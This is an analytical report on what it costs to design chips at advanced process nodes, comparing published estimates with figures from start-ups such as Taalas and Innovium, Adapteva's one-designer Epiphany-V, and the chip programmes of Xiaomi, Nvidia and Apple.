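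A team that began serious design work on Intel's 18A process with version 0.5 of the process design kit had rules and models that could change for another 16 months. According to dates that Wong and colleagues collected, the first outside customers had version 0.3 in September 2022 and an early release of version 0.5 in March 2023. Version 1.0 followed in July 2024.

After each change, physical design engineers have to return to layouts they had already cleaned up, and library designers and IP vendors have to measure and check their circuits again. Nobody seems to publish what this costs. As a made-up example, an update that took 100 physical design engineers three weeks would use about six person-years, or just under $2 million at $300,000 per person-year. Four such updates would cost about $7 million, much less than the price of a 3nm mask set.

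### Masks, tools and licences

Mask prices rise faster with each node than any other cash item with published figures. The table shows the price of a full mask set, in millions of dollars, from three sources. *Photomasks*, Baas's lecture slides from the University of California, Davis, gives figures that Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, presented in 2016. SemiAnalysis published estimates in 2022. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure for 5nm.

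| Node | AMD, 2016 | 2022 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | 2 | over 1 | – |
| 16/14nm | 4 | – | – |
| 7nm | 8–10 | over 10 | – |
| 5nm | – | – | about 30 |
| 3nm | – | towards 40 | – |
| 2nm | – | – | – |

No price for a 2nm mask set seems to be public, though it probably costs at least as much as a 3nm set. The $40 million that Kundojjala and colleagues use for an advanced set in 2026 doesn't independently confirm the 3nm figure, since they also write for SemiAnalysis. Liu and colleagues propose a way to save on masks, so a high price helps their argument.

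Much of the increase after 7nm comes from extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer features with light of a much shorter wavelength. One EUV exposure can replace three or four ordinary ones, so a layer needs fewer masks. But the light can't pass through an ordinary mask, so an EUV mask has to reflect it, and Liu and colleagues put its price at five to eight times that of an ordinary one. A respin that changes only the upper wiring is cheap because, by their figures, the ten masks for those layers come to about $2.3 million of the $30 million.

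Mask prices quoted for the same node can differ because they include different work, as a SemiWiki forum member explained to Bloch, who had asked about prices at 7nm and 5nm. The plates themselves cost far less than the whole job, which includes weeks or months of preparation by well-paid specialists. If a mask price includes that labour, a budget that also lists it under engineering counts it twice.

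Software licences cost more too. Kundojjala and colleagues say tools for 3nm cost three to five times as much as those for 28nm. Nick Ilyadis of the chip company Achronix told Semiconductor Engineering that updated tools may cost 25 per cent more with each generation. Over the five steps from 28nm through 16nm, 10nm, 7nm and 5nm to 3nm, that increase would roughly triple the price, so the two accounts roughly agree.

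Not all of this is due to the node. Prices in EDA contracts typically rise by 3 to 7 per cent a year whatever the customer designs. Over the eleven years between the start of 28nm production and the start of 3nm production, these increases alone multiply the price by 1.4 to 2.1.

A company may also have to license its IP blocks again. A block delivered as RTL can move to a new node like the rest of the design, but a block delivered as a finished layout, such as the analog part of a memory or PCIe interface, works only on the process for which the vendor drew it, though it may also work on others in the same family. Patel and Ahmad (2022) note in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* that IP for TSMC's N5 process also works on N5P, an improved version.

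### What carries over

The eight-core chip needs almost no new architecture at any of these nodes. Its instruction set, its division into blocks and nearly all of its RTL stay the same, and so does the software, as long as the chip behaves as before. The verification team can keep its test environment and reference model, and has to retest only the blocks that changed. Ning and colleagues reflect this in their model by keeping each chip's design and implementation time the same at every node.

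Isadore Katz of Siemens told Semiconductor Engineering that "no one starts from zero between nodes". He argues that companies have learned to describe their designs, from the testbench down to the layout of the cells, in ways that still work when the process changes. They may have to adjust the cells a little at a new node, but the basic arrangement remains.

That is more plausible for the logic than for the layout. Patel and Ahmad report that TSMC's memory cell covers 0.021 square microns on both N5 and N3E, the main 3nm process, while the logic can become up to 56 per cent denser. If engineers moved the eight-core chip from N5 to N3E, they would have to draw a new floorplan, because the cores would shrink while the memory cells in its caches stayed the same size.

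Katz is most clearly right about small steps. TSMC lets customers move an N5 design to its N4 process under the old design rules, which takes little engineering but gives up some of the benefit. According to Patel and Ahmad, MediaTek had its Dimensity 9000 phone chip ready soon after N4 became available because it took this route. To get the smaller area and other gains, customers have to rebuild their logic with the N4 library.

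### What the first users pay

The usual reply to Katz is that someone has to learn the lessons first. Marc Swinnen of Ansys says early customers solve problems by brute force, using methods that an ordinary design team could not have used.

The first users of a process also risk it turning out badly. TSMC's first 3nm process, now called N3B, went into production in late 2022 with poor yields and about 25 EUV layers. TSMC then developed N3E, which has 19, but IP blocks for N3B don't work on it. Patel and Ahmad expected hardly any company except Apple to use N3B in volume. Many others waited, including the design-services firm GUC, which put its IP only on N3E. Apple therefore paid to implement blocks that it couldn't reuse on N3E, while the companies that waited had to do the work only once.

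The IBS estimates are only weak evidence of the size of this penalty. IBS's 7nm figure fell by 16 to 27 per cent. If learning caused the whole drop, the first users paid up to about a third more than later ones. But the 5nm estimate changed by no more than 5 per cent in either direction between 2020 and 2022, which suggests that the penalty was much smaller or that the estimate is too crude to show one.

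Some of the extra spending is voluntary. Apple, Nvidia and AMD have departments that develop their own cells with TSMC, and Wong and colleagues report gains of up to 15 per cent in speed, power and area over the standard ones. A company can avoid this cost by using the standard library and accepting a somewhat worse chip.

### How much of the rise comes from the node

IBS's figures can give a rough answer because their largest item, software, hardly depends on the node. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Expected to Charge $25,000 per 2nm Wafer* reports that software makes up about 40 per cent of IBS's estimate for a 7nm chip and 43 per cent of its much larger estimate for a 2nm chip. The table below, in millions of dollars, applies the 40 per cent to the later 7nm estimate of $249 million. It also assumes that verification has the same share at both nodes, since only the 2nm share is public.

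| Part of the estimate | 7nm | 2nm | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 | 314 | 214 |
| Verification | 53 | 154 | 101 |
| Everything else | 96 | 257 | 161 |
| Total | 249 | 725 | 476 |

Software accounts for about 45 per cent of the rise in IBS's estimates. An unchanged chip would need no more software at 2nm than at 7nm, so IBS must have assumed a chip that does more. Most of the rise in verification probably also comes from the added functions, because engineers can run the old tests on the old RTL at any node.

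The remaining $161 million, about a third of the rise, covers physical design, IP and prototypes, where the node matters most. About $30 million of it could be for more expensive masks, if a 2nm set costs what a 3nm set does. But the $161 million also includes architecture, and a bigger chip needs more physical design on any node, so not all of it is due to the node. Even if half the rise in verification also came from the node, which seems generous, the node's share of the total rise would be under 45 per cent.

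The model by Ning and colleagues gives a similar result for the step from 7nm to 5nm. They estimate tape-out costs of $4.6 million to $6.8 million for four small accelerator blocks at 5nm, which works out at about $80,000 for each additional million transistors. At that rate, the 475 million unique transistors of the eight-core chip would cost roughly $40 million. If the same work had cost nothing at 7nm, and masks cost $20 million more at 5nm, the move to 5nm would account for $60 million of the $200 million increase in IBS's estimate between the two nodes. IBS's chip may well have more unique transistors than this one, which would raise the figure, but the work was not free at 7nm, which lowers it.

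A reasonable guess is that the node accounts for between a sixth and a third of the published rise from 7nm to 2nm. A design that cost $249 million at 7nm would then cost roughly $330 million to $410 million as a new 2nm project, instead of $725 million. A company that already had the 7nm version would pay much less, because it could keep most of the RTL, tests and software. The node's share would be even smaller if the $725 million pays for a platform of several chips, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* says it probably does. Apple, for instance, had put nine products on TSMC's 3nm processes.

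The rest comes from chips with more functions. Wong and colleagues write that chip complexity grows by about 50 per cent a year and design productivity by about 20 per cent. At those rates, effort would grow by 25 per cent a year and nearly quintuple in the seven years between the start of 7nm and 2nm production, whereas IBS's estimate only triples. The growth rates are too round to be strong evidence, and they include some of the effect of the node itself. But they are consistent with Wentzlaff's account in Princeton Engineering's *Open-source platform breaks a bottleneck for high-tech chip design* (2023). He said that fabrication used to be the expensive part and that the balance has since shifted towards exploring, integrating and verifying new features.

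In practice the two causes are linked, because a company pays for a denser node to fit more on the chip. The cost depends heavily on how it uses the space. Moving the eight-core chip from 14nm to 7nm frees nearly two-thirds of its area. If the company fills that area with more copies of the same core, the number of unique transistors hardly changes, and most of the extra work is connecting and testing the copies. If it adds a graphics processor, a video encoder and a neural accelerator instead, it has to design, verify and write software for each of them.

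## Small teams: 7nm start-ups and a one-designer 16nm chip

Start-ups have designed 7nm chips for well under the $217 million to $298 million that IBS has estimated for a chip at that node. One of them, Taalas, says it spent $30 million on a 6nm chip. A single engineer did most of the work on a 1,024-core processor at 16nm, an older node. But these chips were unusually easy to design for their size, and the published totals leave out some of the work.

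### What start-ups spend at 7nm

The $50 million to $75 million that SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 for 7nm start-ups covers design, tape-out and software, so it has roughly the same scope as IBS's estimates. SemiAnalysis had worked with these start-ups but doesn't name them or describe their chips, and it warns that costs vary wildly with the type of chip.

Innovium, which made chips for data-centre network switches, provides a rough check because its funding figures are public. Nick Ilyadis of Achronix told Semiconductor Engineering that the company built its first chip with $150 million. Innovium raised $402 million and still had $145 million when it agreed to sell itself to Marvell in 2021, so it had spent at most about $257 million, including on sales and management.

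The ceiling is approximate. Innovium was already selling chips, so it could spend revenue as well as its investors' money. According to Marvell (2021), the $145 million also included "exercise proceeds", the money that staff pay to turn stock options into shares, so less of the investors' cash was left than the figure suggests.

Innovium also spent most of the money on 16nm chips. The Next Platform, a news site about data-centre hardware, reports that Innovium made its first two chips at 16nm and only the third, the Teralynx 8, at 7nm. So Innovium needed two to three times as much money for a 16nm chip as SemiAnalysis's clients needed for 7nm ones. The type of chip is a likely reason. The first Teralynx had 256 SerDes, circuits that send data off the chip at very high speed, and their analog parts take a lot of labour to design. Innovium had about $107 million left for the two later chips,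 and customers were still testing the 7nm one when Marvell made its offer.

Gazettabyte's *Marvell’s latest acquisition* reports that Innovium had 230 staff at that point, 185 of them in research and development. If the research and development team grew steadily over six and a half years, it did about 600 person-years of work, or 200 for each of the three chips. At $300,000 per person-year, the labour for each chip cost about $60 million.

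### A budget for a 7nm start-up

In a hypothetical budget, $50 million to $75 million pays for a start-up to design a 7nm accelerator in two years. The start-up employs an average of 40 hardware engineers and 20 software engineers, buys its PCIe and memory interfaces, and gets a working chip from its first mask set.

| Item | Where the number comes from | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware engineers | 80 person-years at $300,000; team size assumed | $24M |
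| Software engineers | 40 person-years at $300,000; team size assumed | $12M |
| Design tools | 2016 licence prices, adjusted for node; number of licences assumed | $8M |
| IP blocks | 2016 prices at 16nm, extrapolated to 7nm | $5M |
| Masks | One full 7nm set | $10M |
| Wafers, packages and test boards | Assumed | $2M |
| Servers and emulation | Assumed | $3M |
| Total | | $64M |

The tool and IP prices are based on those Khazraee and colleagues collected in late 2016. A front-end licence then cost $4,000 a month and a back-end licence $20,000. Raising both by 25 per cent for each of the two steps from 16nm to 7nm, as Ilyadis suggests, gives about $6,000 and $31,000. The budget assumes 30 front-end licences for two years and 10 back-end licences for one.

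At 16nm, the start-up would pay about $900,000 for a PCIe interface and $875,000 for a memory interface. Most of that is for the PHYs, the partly analog circuits that drive signals off the chip. Their combined price rose by about 70 per cent from 28nm to 16nm. If it rose as fast over each of the next two steps, the PHYs would cost $4.4 million at 7nm, and the controllers and standard cells would bring the IP bill to nearly $5 million. This extrapolation is shaky, but even doubling the result would add less than a tenth to the total.

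The first wafers cost little. *CATCH* assumes 13 cents per square millimetre for 7nm silicon, or about $9,000 for a whole wafer. The computing entry is the weakest because Khazraee and colleagues give no price for it.

The total depends on the team size chosen, so the fact that it falls within SemiAnalysis's range proves nothing. It is more informative to calculate how much labour a given budget covers. Items other than labour come to $28 million, so a start-up that spends $50 million can pay for about 73 person-years, and one that spends $75 million can pay for about 157. Gartner estimated that a mid-range 7nm SoC takes 500 engineer-years. The start-ups must therefore have designed much simpler chips or had much of the work done elsewhere.

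The budget also includes no money for fixing a serious mistake. A full respin would cost another $10 million for masks and $4.5 million to pay the team for three more months, bringing the total to nearly $79 million.

*Chiplet Cloud* (2023), a paper that proposes a chip for running language models, extends Khazraee and colleagues' cost model to 7nm. Its estimate is lower than the table's, at about $35 million for masks, tools, IP, packaging, server design and labour. Labour probably accounts for most of the difference. For a deep-learning accelerator, the original model allows only 30 person-months of front-end work, which Khazraee and colleagues estimated from an academic description of a finished design. A start-up that still has to work out what to build will need far more. *Chiplet Cloud* argues that the savings over GPUs would justify even $100 million.

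### Start-ups at 6nm and below

Taalas is one of the few start-ups to have published both its headcount and its spending. Its first chip, the HC1, permanently stores the parameters of one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in its transistors. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by co-founder Bajic, reports that 24 people brought the chip to market for $30 million. It has 53 billion transistors and measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest a lithography machine can print. TSMC made it at 6nm, an improved version of its 7nm process.

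Taalas's spending is consistent with its headcount. If the company grew steadily from its three founders to 24 people in two and a half years, it used about 34 person-years, or $10 million of labour. That leaves $20 million for masks, tools, wafers and the unnamed outside partners Bajic mentions. Even if all 24 people had been there from the start, labour would have cost $18 million.

For start-ups designing chips at 5nm and below, public sources usually report the money raised, which can be far more than the company has spent on its chip. The table compares four of these start-ups with Taalas.

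| Start-up | Node | Money | People | Known design partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas | 6nm | $30M spent | 24 | Unnamed partners |
| VSORA | 5nm | About $66M raised | – | GUC |
| Ceremorphic | 5nm | $50M raised | About 160 engineers | – |
| Etched | 4nm | $800M raised | – | – |
| Tensordyne | 3nm | $211M raised | 51–200 | Broadcom |

The French company VSORA announced the tape-out of its Jotunn8 accelerator in October 2025, less than six months after raising €40 million (Harme, 2025, *VSORA unveils Jotunn8 AI chip after EUR €40 million boost*). Peddie's *Vsora shifts from vehicles to data center AI inferencing* puts its total funding at at least about $65.7 million. But Khaled Maalej had founded the company ten years earlier, in 2015, to develop signal-processing IP for other chipmakers (Clarke, *European AI processor developer gets €40m for manufacturing*). In a statement on Design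 & Reuse, Maalej credits the design-services firm GUC with the physical design, the packaging and the IP that connects the chip's pieces to one another and to its memory.

Ceremorphic's figures are harder to believe. YesPress (2026), a site that profiles companies, reports that Ceremorphic has taped out 5nm silicon with around 160 engineers and $50 million. At $300,000 a year each, those engineers would use up the money in about a year. But Ceremorphic has a large design centre in Hyderabad, where salaries are much lower, and it may have had funding beyond the $50 million.

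Etched (2026) announced a working chip after raising $800 million. The chip alone must have cost much less than that, because the company received $500 million of the money only the previous December and sells complete racks of servers. The Next Web's *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* (2026) reports that the first silicon worked without a respin.

Tensordyne taped out its 3nm Napier chip in 2026 together with Broadcom. Converge Digest reports that the chip has 138 billion transistors and 144 gigabytes of HBM, fast memory that sits beside the processor in the same package. The funding and staff figures come from Clera, a recruitment site, and are only a rough guide.

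VSORA and Tensordyne both use HBM and relied on a design partner. Taalas avoided HBM and advanced packaging. A small headcount at 5nm or 3nm may therefore be due more to the company buying work from others than to the chip needing little work.

### Epiphany-V

The clearest record of a small team's hours is for a chip on an older node, 16nm. *Epiphany-V* (Olofsson, 2016) describes this processor, which Olofsson's company Adapteva designed with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. It has 1,024 identical cores, 64 megabytes of memory and 4.56 billion transistors on 117 square millimetres. Olofsson lists everyone who worked on the chip.

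| Designer | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Andreas Olofsson | Everything not listed below | 4,100 |
| Ola Jeppsson | Simulator and software development kit | 500 |
| Contractor A | Floating-point unit | 200 |
| Contractor B | Verification engine | 200 |
| Contractor C | Support for the design tools | 112 |
| Total | | 5,112 |

The design took ten months in total: one for the architecture, three for the RTL, one for integrating the IP, three for setting up the design tools and two for the layout. Olofsson writes that constant changes to the architecture, the RTL and the tools kept stalling the project, which had a fixed budget. He finished the chip by himself from January 2016 to stay within that budget, though he hadn't planned to work almost alone.

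At 2,000 hours a year, 5,112 hours is about 2.6 person-years. Olofsson worked 4,100 hours in less than a year, which is more than two years of full-time work. Even spread over a full year, that is about 80 hours a week. Counting only one year of his salary would therefore miss about half of his effort.

Olofsson claims this shows that a company can design an advanced chip for one-hundredth of the usual cost. He puts the usual cost at $20 million to $1 billion, so one-hundredth could be anywhere from $200,000 to $10 million. He does not publish a total cost for his own chip.

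The claim is about right for labour. Gartner estimated that a mid-range SoC at 14nm took 200 engineer-years, nearly 80 times as much as Epiphany-V, though Gartner's SoC would have had many more different functions. The claim is more doubtful for total cost, because a small team pays as much for masks as a large one. At $300,000 per person-year, the labour comes to about $770,000, while Khazraee and colleagues put a full 16nm mask set at $5.7 million. Labour and masks together would cost about $6.5 million. For that to be one-hundredth of the usual cost, a conventional chip would have to cost $650 million, more than twice IBS's highest estimate for the node, $310 million.

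The claim is more plausible if Adapteva shared a mask set with other customers, which Olofsson doesn't mention. His chip fills about 14 per cent of the area that a lithography machine can print at once. If Adapteva paid that share of the mask bill, labour and masks would cost about $1.5 million, or roughly one-hundredth of the usual cost, excluding tools and IP.

Olofsson wrote the paper before the chips came back from TSMC, so it shows what it took to reach tape-out but has no measurements of speed or power.

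### What made these chips cheap

Repeating a design saves the most effort. Epiphany-V's engineers had to design only one core, which has about 4.5 million transistors, and the circuits at the chip's edge. The eight-core chip that Ning and colleagues modelled has 475 million unique transistors, about 100 times as many as that core. Olofsson calculates that his team designed 900,000 transistors an hour, but the rate falls below 900 if the repeated core is counted only once.

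The same effect appears in Khazraee and colleagues' model of a 16nm Bitcoin-mining chip, which contains 1,818 copies of a block with 323,000 gates. They price physical design at about 26 cents per gate and count the repeated block only once, so its layout costs about $85,000. Laying out every copy separately would cost $154 million.

Repeating a core saves effort only if the copies are easy to join. Olofsson designed the core as a tile whose wires end at matching points on opposite edges, so neighbouring tiles connect when they touch, with no further chip-level wiring between them. He tried other ways of assembling the chip, but it was too large for his server's memory. The server, a single four-core machine from 2010, could still turn the finished RTL into a layout in 18 to 30 hours.

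Repetition also allows a slower clock, because a designer who needs more performance can add copies instead of making each one faster, if the work splits well among them. The deep-learning chip in Khazraee and colleagues' 16nm model runs at 617 MHz, which gives each signal about eight times as long to arrive as a 5 GHz clock would. Physical design engineers then have far fewer slow paths to fix.

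Start-ups also save work by buying their interfaces, which cost the start-up in the example about as much as 16 person-years. Taalas is at least partly an exception. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Bajic says his engineers used nothing off the shelf and drew much of the layout by hand. This was presumably feasible because so much of the chip repeats a few simple structures.

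Taalas saved on software instead. The HC1 can run only one model, so customers don't need a compiler to translate other models for it. To support a new model, Taalas redesigns only two of the chip's metal layers. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, Taalas stored the parameters in so few bits that the model's answers got somewhat worse. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) calls the HC1 a test chip, although Taalas presents it as its first product.

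SemiAnalysis's clients also avoided the extra costs of being first on a node, because the 7nm process was four years old by 2022.

### What the totals leave out

Published totals come from companies that produced a chip, so they leave out spending by start-ups that failed before then. In 2022, SemiAnalysis reported layoffs at several AI start-ups and expected many to fail. Untether AI, a Canadian start-up, later stopped supporting its products when AMD took on its engineers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD scoops entire Untether AI chip team*. Suppose five start-ups spend $60 million each and only two produce a working chip. Each of those two can truthfully report $60 million, but the investors as a group have paid $150 million per working chip.

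The successful teams also had experience from earlier work that others had funded. One of Innovium's founders had been chief technology officer for switching at Broadcom for more than a decade, and another had been a vice president of engineering there. Bajic writes that many of his colleagues at Taalas have worked together for over twenty years. Epiphany-V was the fifth generation of an architecture that Olofsson invented in 2008. He rewrote 95 per cent of the RTL for it, but he already knew that the tiled design worked.

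The figures also exclude work done by outsiders. Epiphany-V runs programs written for two of its predecessors and uses a free, open-source compiler. Outside groups, including two universities, wrote most of its other programming tools. Olofsson's table counts 500 hours for the simulator and development kit but none of this earlier work. For VSORA and Tensordyne, the figures exclude the engineers at their design partners, GUC and Broadcom. The start-ups' spending may include the partners' fees, but a design partner can also recover some of its costs later through the price of each chip.

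### Chips that a small team can't build this way

Repetition helps with only a few of the blocks in a phone processor, and engineers also have to check how the blocks affect one another. Semiconductor Engineering reports that an array of identical arithmetic units largely avoids the complications of heat, electrical noise and the many ways customers use a phone processor.

General-purpose server processors are harder still to verify because they have to run decades of existing software without errors. SemiAnalysis reports that Intel needed six revisions of its Ice Lake server chip before shipping it. The next one, Sapphire Rapids, had gone through twelve by mid-2022 and still wasn't ready. SemiAnalysis blames weaknesses in Intel's verification and says AMD and Nvidia do much better. Intel sells enough chips to absorb the cost of new masks, but a single full respin would use up more than a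 fifth of the original budget of the start-up in the example.

A chip that has to compete with Nvidia's across many AI models can still have a repetitive layout, but its maker has to write compilers and libraries for whatever customers want to run. The example pays for 40 person-years of software work, which might be enough for a few known models. At $300,000 per person-year, IBS's software budget for a 2nm chip would pay for about 26 times as many person-years.

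Chips with very fast new interfaces fall in between. Innovium built one with fewer than 200 development engineers, but former Broadcom switch designers led the work, and the company's first chip, at 16nm, cost $150 million.

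## Large in-house programmes: Xiaomi, NVIDIA and Apple

By the time the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi launched its first 3nm phone processor, the XRING O1, in May 2025, it had spent 13.5 billion yuan (about $1.9 billion) on developing chips. SemiAnalysis puts design costs at more than $100 million for Nvidia and $170 million to $260 million for Apple. Xiaomi licensed its processor cores, yet its figure is at least seven times Apple's because it covers a whole department over four years, while the other two can cover only a small part of what Nvidia and Apple spend on chips. Measured on the same basis, Apple spends several times as much as Xiaomi.

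### What Xiaomi's total includes

The 13.5 billion yuan figure comes from a post by Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, a few days before the launch. In the English text in Slkor's *Xiaomi Xuanjie 01, 3nm Flagship Processor* (2025), Lei describes it as the total spent on research and development for Xuanjie (the Chinese name for both the XRING programme and its chips) by the end of April 2025. He added that the team had more than 2,500 members and would spend over 6 billion yuan in 2025, and that Xiaomi had committed at least 50 billion yuan over at least ten years.

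Some news reports presented this as the cost of one chip. Reuters' *Xiaomi has started mass producing self-developed Xring O1 chip* (2025) reported that Xiaomi had invested 13.5 billion yuan to develop the O1 and would invest at least 50 billion more, but in Lei's post the 50 billion is the total for the whole plan. China Daily's *XRing O1 result of $1.9b investment by tech major seeking semiconductor edge* correctly gives the plan as 50 billion yuan from 2021 to 2031, but also attributes all the spending so far to the O1.

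The money also paid for at least one other finished chip, the T1, which Xiaomi launched on the same day as the O1. The T1 is a smartwatch chip with the company's first 4G modem, the circuit that connects a device to a mobile network. According to Caixin Global's *Xiaomi Unveils First Self-Developed 3nm System-on-Chip Rivaling Apple's A18 Pro* (2025), the subsidiary behind both chips also develops power-management and imaging chips. Xiaomi announced three more large chips in August 2026, so its engineers must have been working on some of them well before April 2025.

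As with the start-ups, the published total excludes earlier work that gave the team some of its experience. In its first attempt, Xiaomi founded a chip subsidiary, Pinecone, in 2014 and released a 28nm phone processor, the Surge S1, in 2017. TechNode's *Xiaomi 17 debuts Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5* (2025) reports that only about 600,000 phones using it were sold. Xiaomi then stopped work on large chips until early 2021, making small ones for charging, imaging and battery management in the meantime.

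Xiaomi's programme is very large by Chinese standards. 阮's *小米3纳米自研芯片成色几何?* compares it with chip designers listed on China's domestic stock exchanges. The median company had 437 research and development staff in 2024 and spent 357 million yuan, about a seventeenth of Xiaomi's budget for 2025. The largest team at any of these companies had 2,387 people.

### From 2,500 people to person-years

Four years of work by 2,500 people would be 10,000 person-years, which is an upper limit because the team was much smaller for most of that time. Interconnected's *Overachievement Xiaomi's decade long chip development journey*, a translation of an article by the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, reports that the team had two to three hundred people at the end of 2021 and nearly a thousand at the end of 2022. Recruitment was slow at first because the programme was secret and experienced engineers preferred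 start-ups. When investors lost interest in those start-ups in 2022, many of the engineers moved to Xiaomi.

The table assumes that the team grew steadily between these dates. The figure of 1,640 for the end of 2023 is interpolated.

| Period | Staff at start and end | Average | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 to 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 2022 | 250 to 1,000 | 625 | 625 |
| 2023 | 1,000 to 1,640 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
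| January 2024 to April 2025 | 1,640 to 2,500 | 2,070 | 2,760 |
| Total | | | 4,830 |

So the programme took about half the upper limit. The engineering effort was somewhat lower, since Jiemian News describes most, but not all, of the 2,500 as research and development staff.

Xiaomi taped out the O1 in January 2024, when the whole programme had used about 2,100 person-years. The first chips came back on 22 May, and by the next morning engineers had them working in phones. They then spent a year testing the chip's stability, tuning it and adapting software to it. More than half of the programme's effort came after the tape-out, though a growing share of that later work must have gone into other chips.

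Estimating the effort spent on the O1 also requires subtracting the T1's share from the programme's total. The component vendor Kinghelm says that 600 people developed the T1 and tested it for 15 months in more than 100 cities. Kinghelm is a weak source for this, but a large team is plausible because a modem has to work with many different networks. If the T1 took a quarter of the programme's effort throughout, the other chips took about 1,600 person-years up to the O1's tape-out and 3,600 up to April 2025.

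The figure for the O1 is probably between those two numbers, because the lower one leaves out the testing and software work after tape-out, and the higher one includes early work on the O1's successors.

Dividing 13.5 billion yuan by 4,830 person-years gives 2.8 million yuan, or about $390,000, per person-year, covering all costs, including tools and masks. At that rate the O1 cost between $620 million and $1.4 billion. IBS's latest estimate for a 3nm chip, $581 million, has much the same scope and is just below that range, so Xiaomi probably spent a good deal more than IBS would have predicted, as one would expect of a new team that had to recruit its engineers and work out its procedures while designing the chip.

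The total is at least consistent with the headcount. Labour would cost about $970 million at $200,000 per person-year, which is a guess for a team mostly in China. Tools and IP would add about $480 million at $100,000 per person-year, the rate used for the invented accelerator. That leaves roughly $420 million for masks, wafers, servers, laboratories and emulators. Emulators alone can be a large expense; Kundojjala and colleagues give the example of a customer with $50 million worth of them.

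### What Xiaomi licensed and what it did itself

The O1 has 19 billion transistors and uses TSMC's N3E process, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi unveils self developed Xuanjie O1 chip using 3nm process* (2025). Its main processor cores, its graphics processor and the interconnect that joins the chip's blocks are Arm designs that Xiaomi licensed, according to Raphael's *Xiaomi's New Self-Developed Silicon Powered by Arm Marks a 15-year Alliance Milestone*, a post on Arm's website. Raphael credits Xiaomi's own team with the back-end and system-level design.

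The chip also has no modem, so Xiaomi buys a separate one from another company. The research firm Canalys argues that this was the best choice, because a few companies hold most of the patents and a phone modem has to work with 2G, 3G, 4G and 5G networks around the world.

Buying interfaces made the start-ups' chips cheap to design, but the O1 still needed a lot of physical design because Xiaomi wanted it to compete with the fastest phone processors. Jiemian News reports that engineers modified or redesigned more than 480 standard cells for the processor cores, nearly a third of the number in the 3nm libraries. They went through hundreds of versions to get the fastest core to 3.9 GHz. Much of this work was optional, like Apple's work on its own cells.

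Liang reports in *Lei Jun's ten-year bet* that Lei put the cost of the tape-out at $20 million, about 1 per cent of the programme's spending up to April 2025. DIGITIMES's *How a US$20M TSMC tape-out led to Xiaomi's 3nm breakthrough* says this was the cost of the first 3nm tape-out, so any later ones would be extra.

Twenty million dollars is about half of SemiAnalysis's 2022 estimate for a 3nm mask set. N3E uses fewer EUV masks, which could explain part of the gap. SemiAnalysis's estimate may also have been too high, or Lei may have left out some of the cost.

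### The chips of 2026

In August 2026, Xiaomi presented three more chips. The O3 succeeds the O1 as a 3nm phone processor and has 24 billion transistors. The O100 is a 6nm accelerator for running AI models on phones, robots and cars, and the D100 is a 3nm chip for automated driving. China Daily's *Xiaomi launches three self-developed chips* (2026) reports that Xiaomi had taped out and tested all three, and that the O100 and D100 would go into products in 2027.

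Lei also said that Xiaomi had now spent more than 21 billion yuan and had nearly 3,000 people on its chip team, as 林 (2026) reported in *210亿捧出三颗芯片，雷军：小米手机将搭载玄戒O3上市*. eWeek's *Xiaomi Launches Xring O3 Chip Reportedly Built on TSMC 3nm* (2026) cites slightly different figures from Reuters, more than 20 billion yuan and more than 3,000 people.

Xiaomi had therefore spent another 7.5 billion yuan in 16 months, or about 5.6 billion a year, close to its budget for 2025. An average of 2,750 people over that time adds about 3,700 person-years, bringing the programme's total to roughly 8,500. Spending per person-year fell from 2.8 million yuan to about 2 million. Xiaomi may have already bought much of the equipment it needed, but the headcount estimates are too rough to support a firm conclusion.

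Xiaomi has spread the cost over few customers so far. At the launch of the O1, Lei calculated that if Xiaomi sold only a million of the chips, the research and development cost per phone would exceed $1,000, which implies that he attributed at least $1 billion to the O1. Dividing the whole 13.5 billion yuan among a million devices gives 13,500 yuan each, ten times the average price of a Xiaomi phone in the first half of 2026.

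Actual sales were about that low. AsiaOne's *Xiaomi launches new Xring chip, partners with TSMC for production, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Xiaomi had shipped just over a million devices with the O1, about 150,000 of them phones. eWeek describes the million as the total for all XRING chips, so it may include watches with the T1. Xiaomi's target for the O3's first phone, a folding model, was 200,000 to 300,000 units.

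At these volumes the programme makes sense only as a long-term investment, and such investments can fail. Xiaomi's rival OPPO put more than 10 billion yuan into its chip subsidiary, Zeku, in less than four years. Zeku was about as large as Xiaomi's programme is now when OPPO closed it in May 2023 and laid off its 3,000 employees.

### Nvidia and Apple

Kundojjala and colleagues present their figures for Nvidia and Apple as case studies in a discussion of design costs from 28nm to 3nm. The Nvidia case is Blackwell, a graphics processor for data centres. SemiAnalysis sells the cost breakdown to subscribers, so what the figures include isn't public, though the number of engineers involved rules out some possibilities.

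At $300,000 in pay and $100,000 in tools and IP per person-year, $100 million would cover a $40 million mask set and about 150 person-years of work. Innovium's engineers needed about 200 person-years for each of their network switch chips, at 16nm and 7nm. Nvidia is very unlikely to have designed Blackwell, one of the largest processors in the world, with less. Either "more than $100 million" means a great deal more, or the figure leaves out most of the work that Blackwell shares with other Nvidia chips.

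Apple's figure of $170 million to $260 million is easier to test because Kundojjala and colleagues also put the number of its chip designers at more than 8,000. These designers work on the A-series chips for phones, the M-series for computers and tablets, and modems. At $300,000 a year each, they cost $2.4 billion a year, so Apple's figure would pay them for four to six weeks.

Tom's Hardware counted nine Apple products on TSMC's 3nm processes. If Apple's designers had spent three years working only on these, each product would have taken about 2,700 person-years, or $800 million of labour. The true figure is lower because the designers also worked on modems and on chips for other nodes. But the labour cost per product would fall to $260 million only if that other work took more than two-thirds of their time.

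One explanation that fits the numbers is that SemiAnalysis counted only what one more chip adds to Apple's costs. A $40 million mask set would leave $130 million to $220 million, enough to pay for 325 to 550 person-years by engineers who worked on that chip alone. That much work is plausible for a chip that reuses Apple's existing processor cores.

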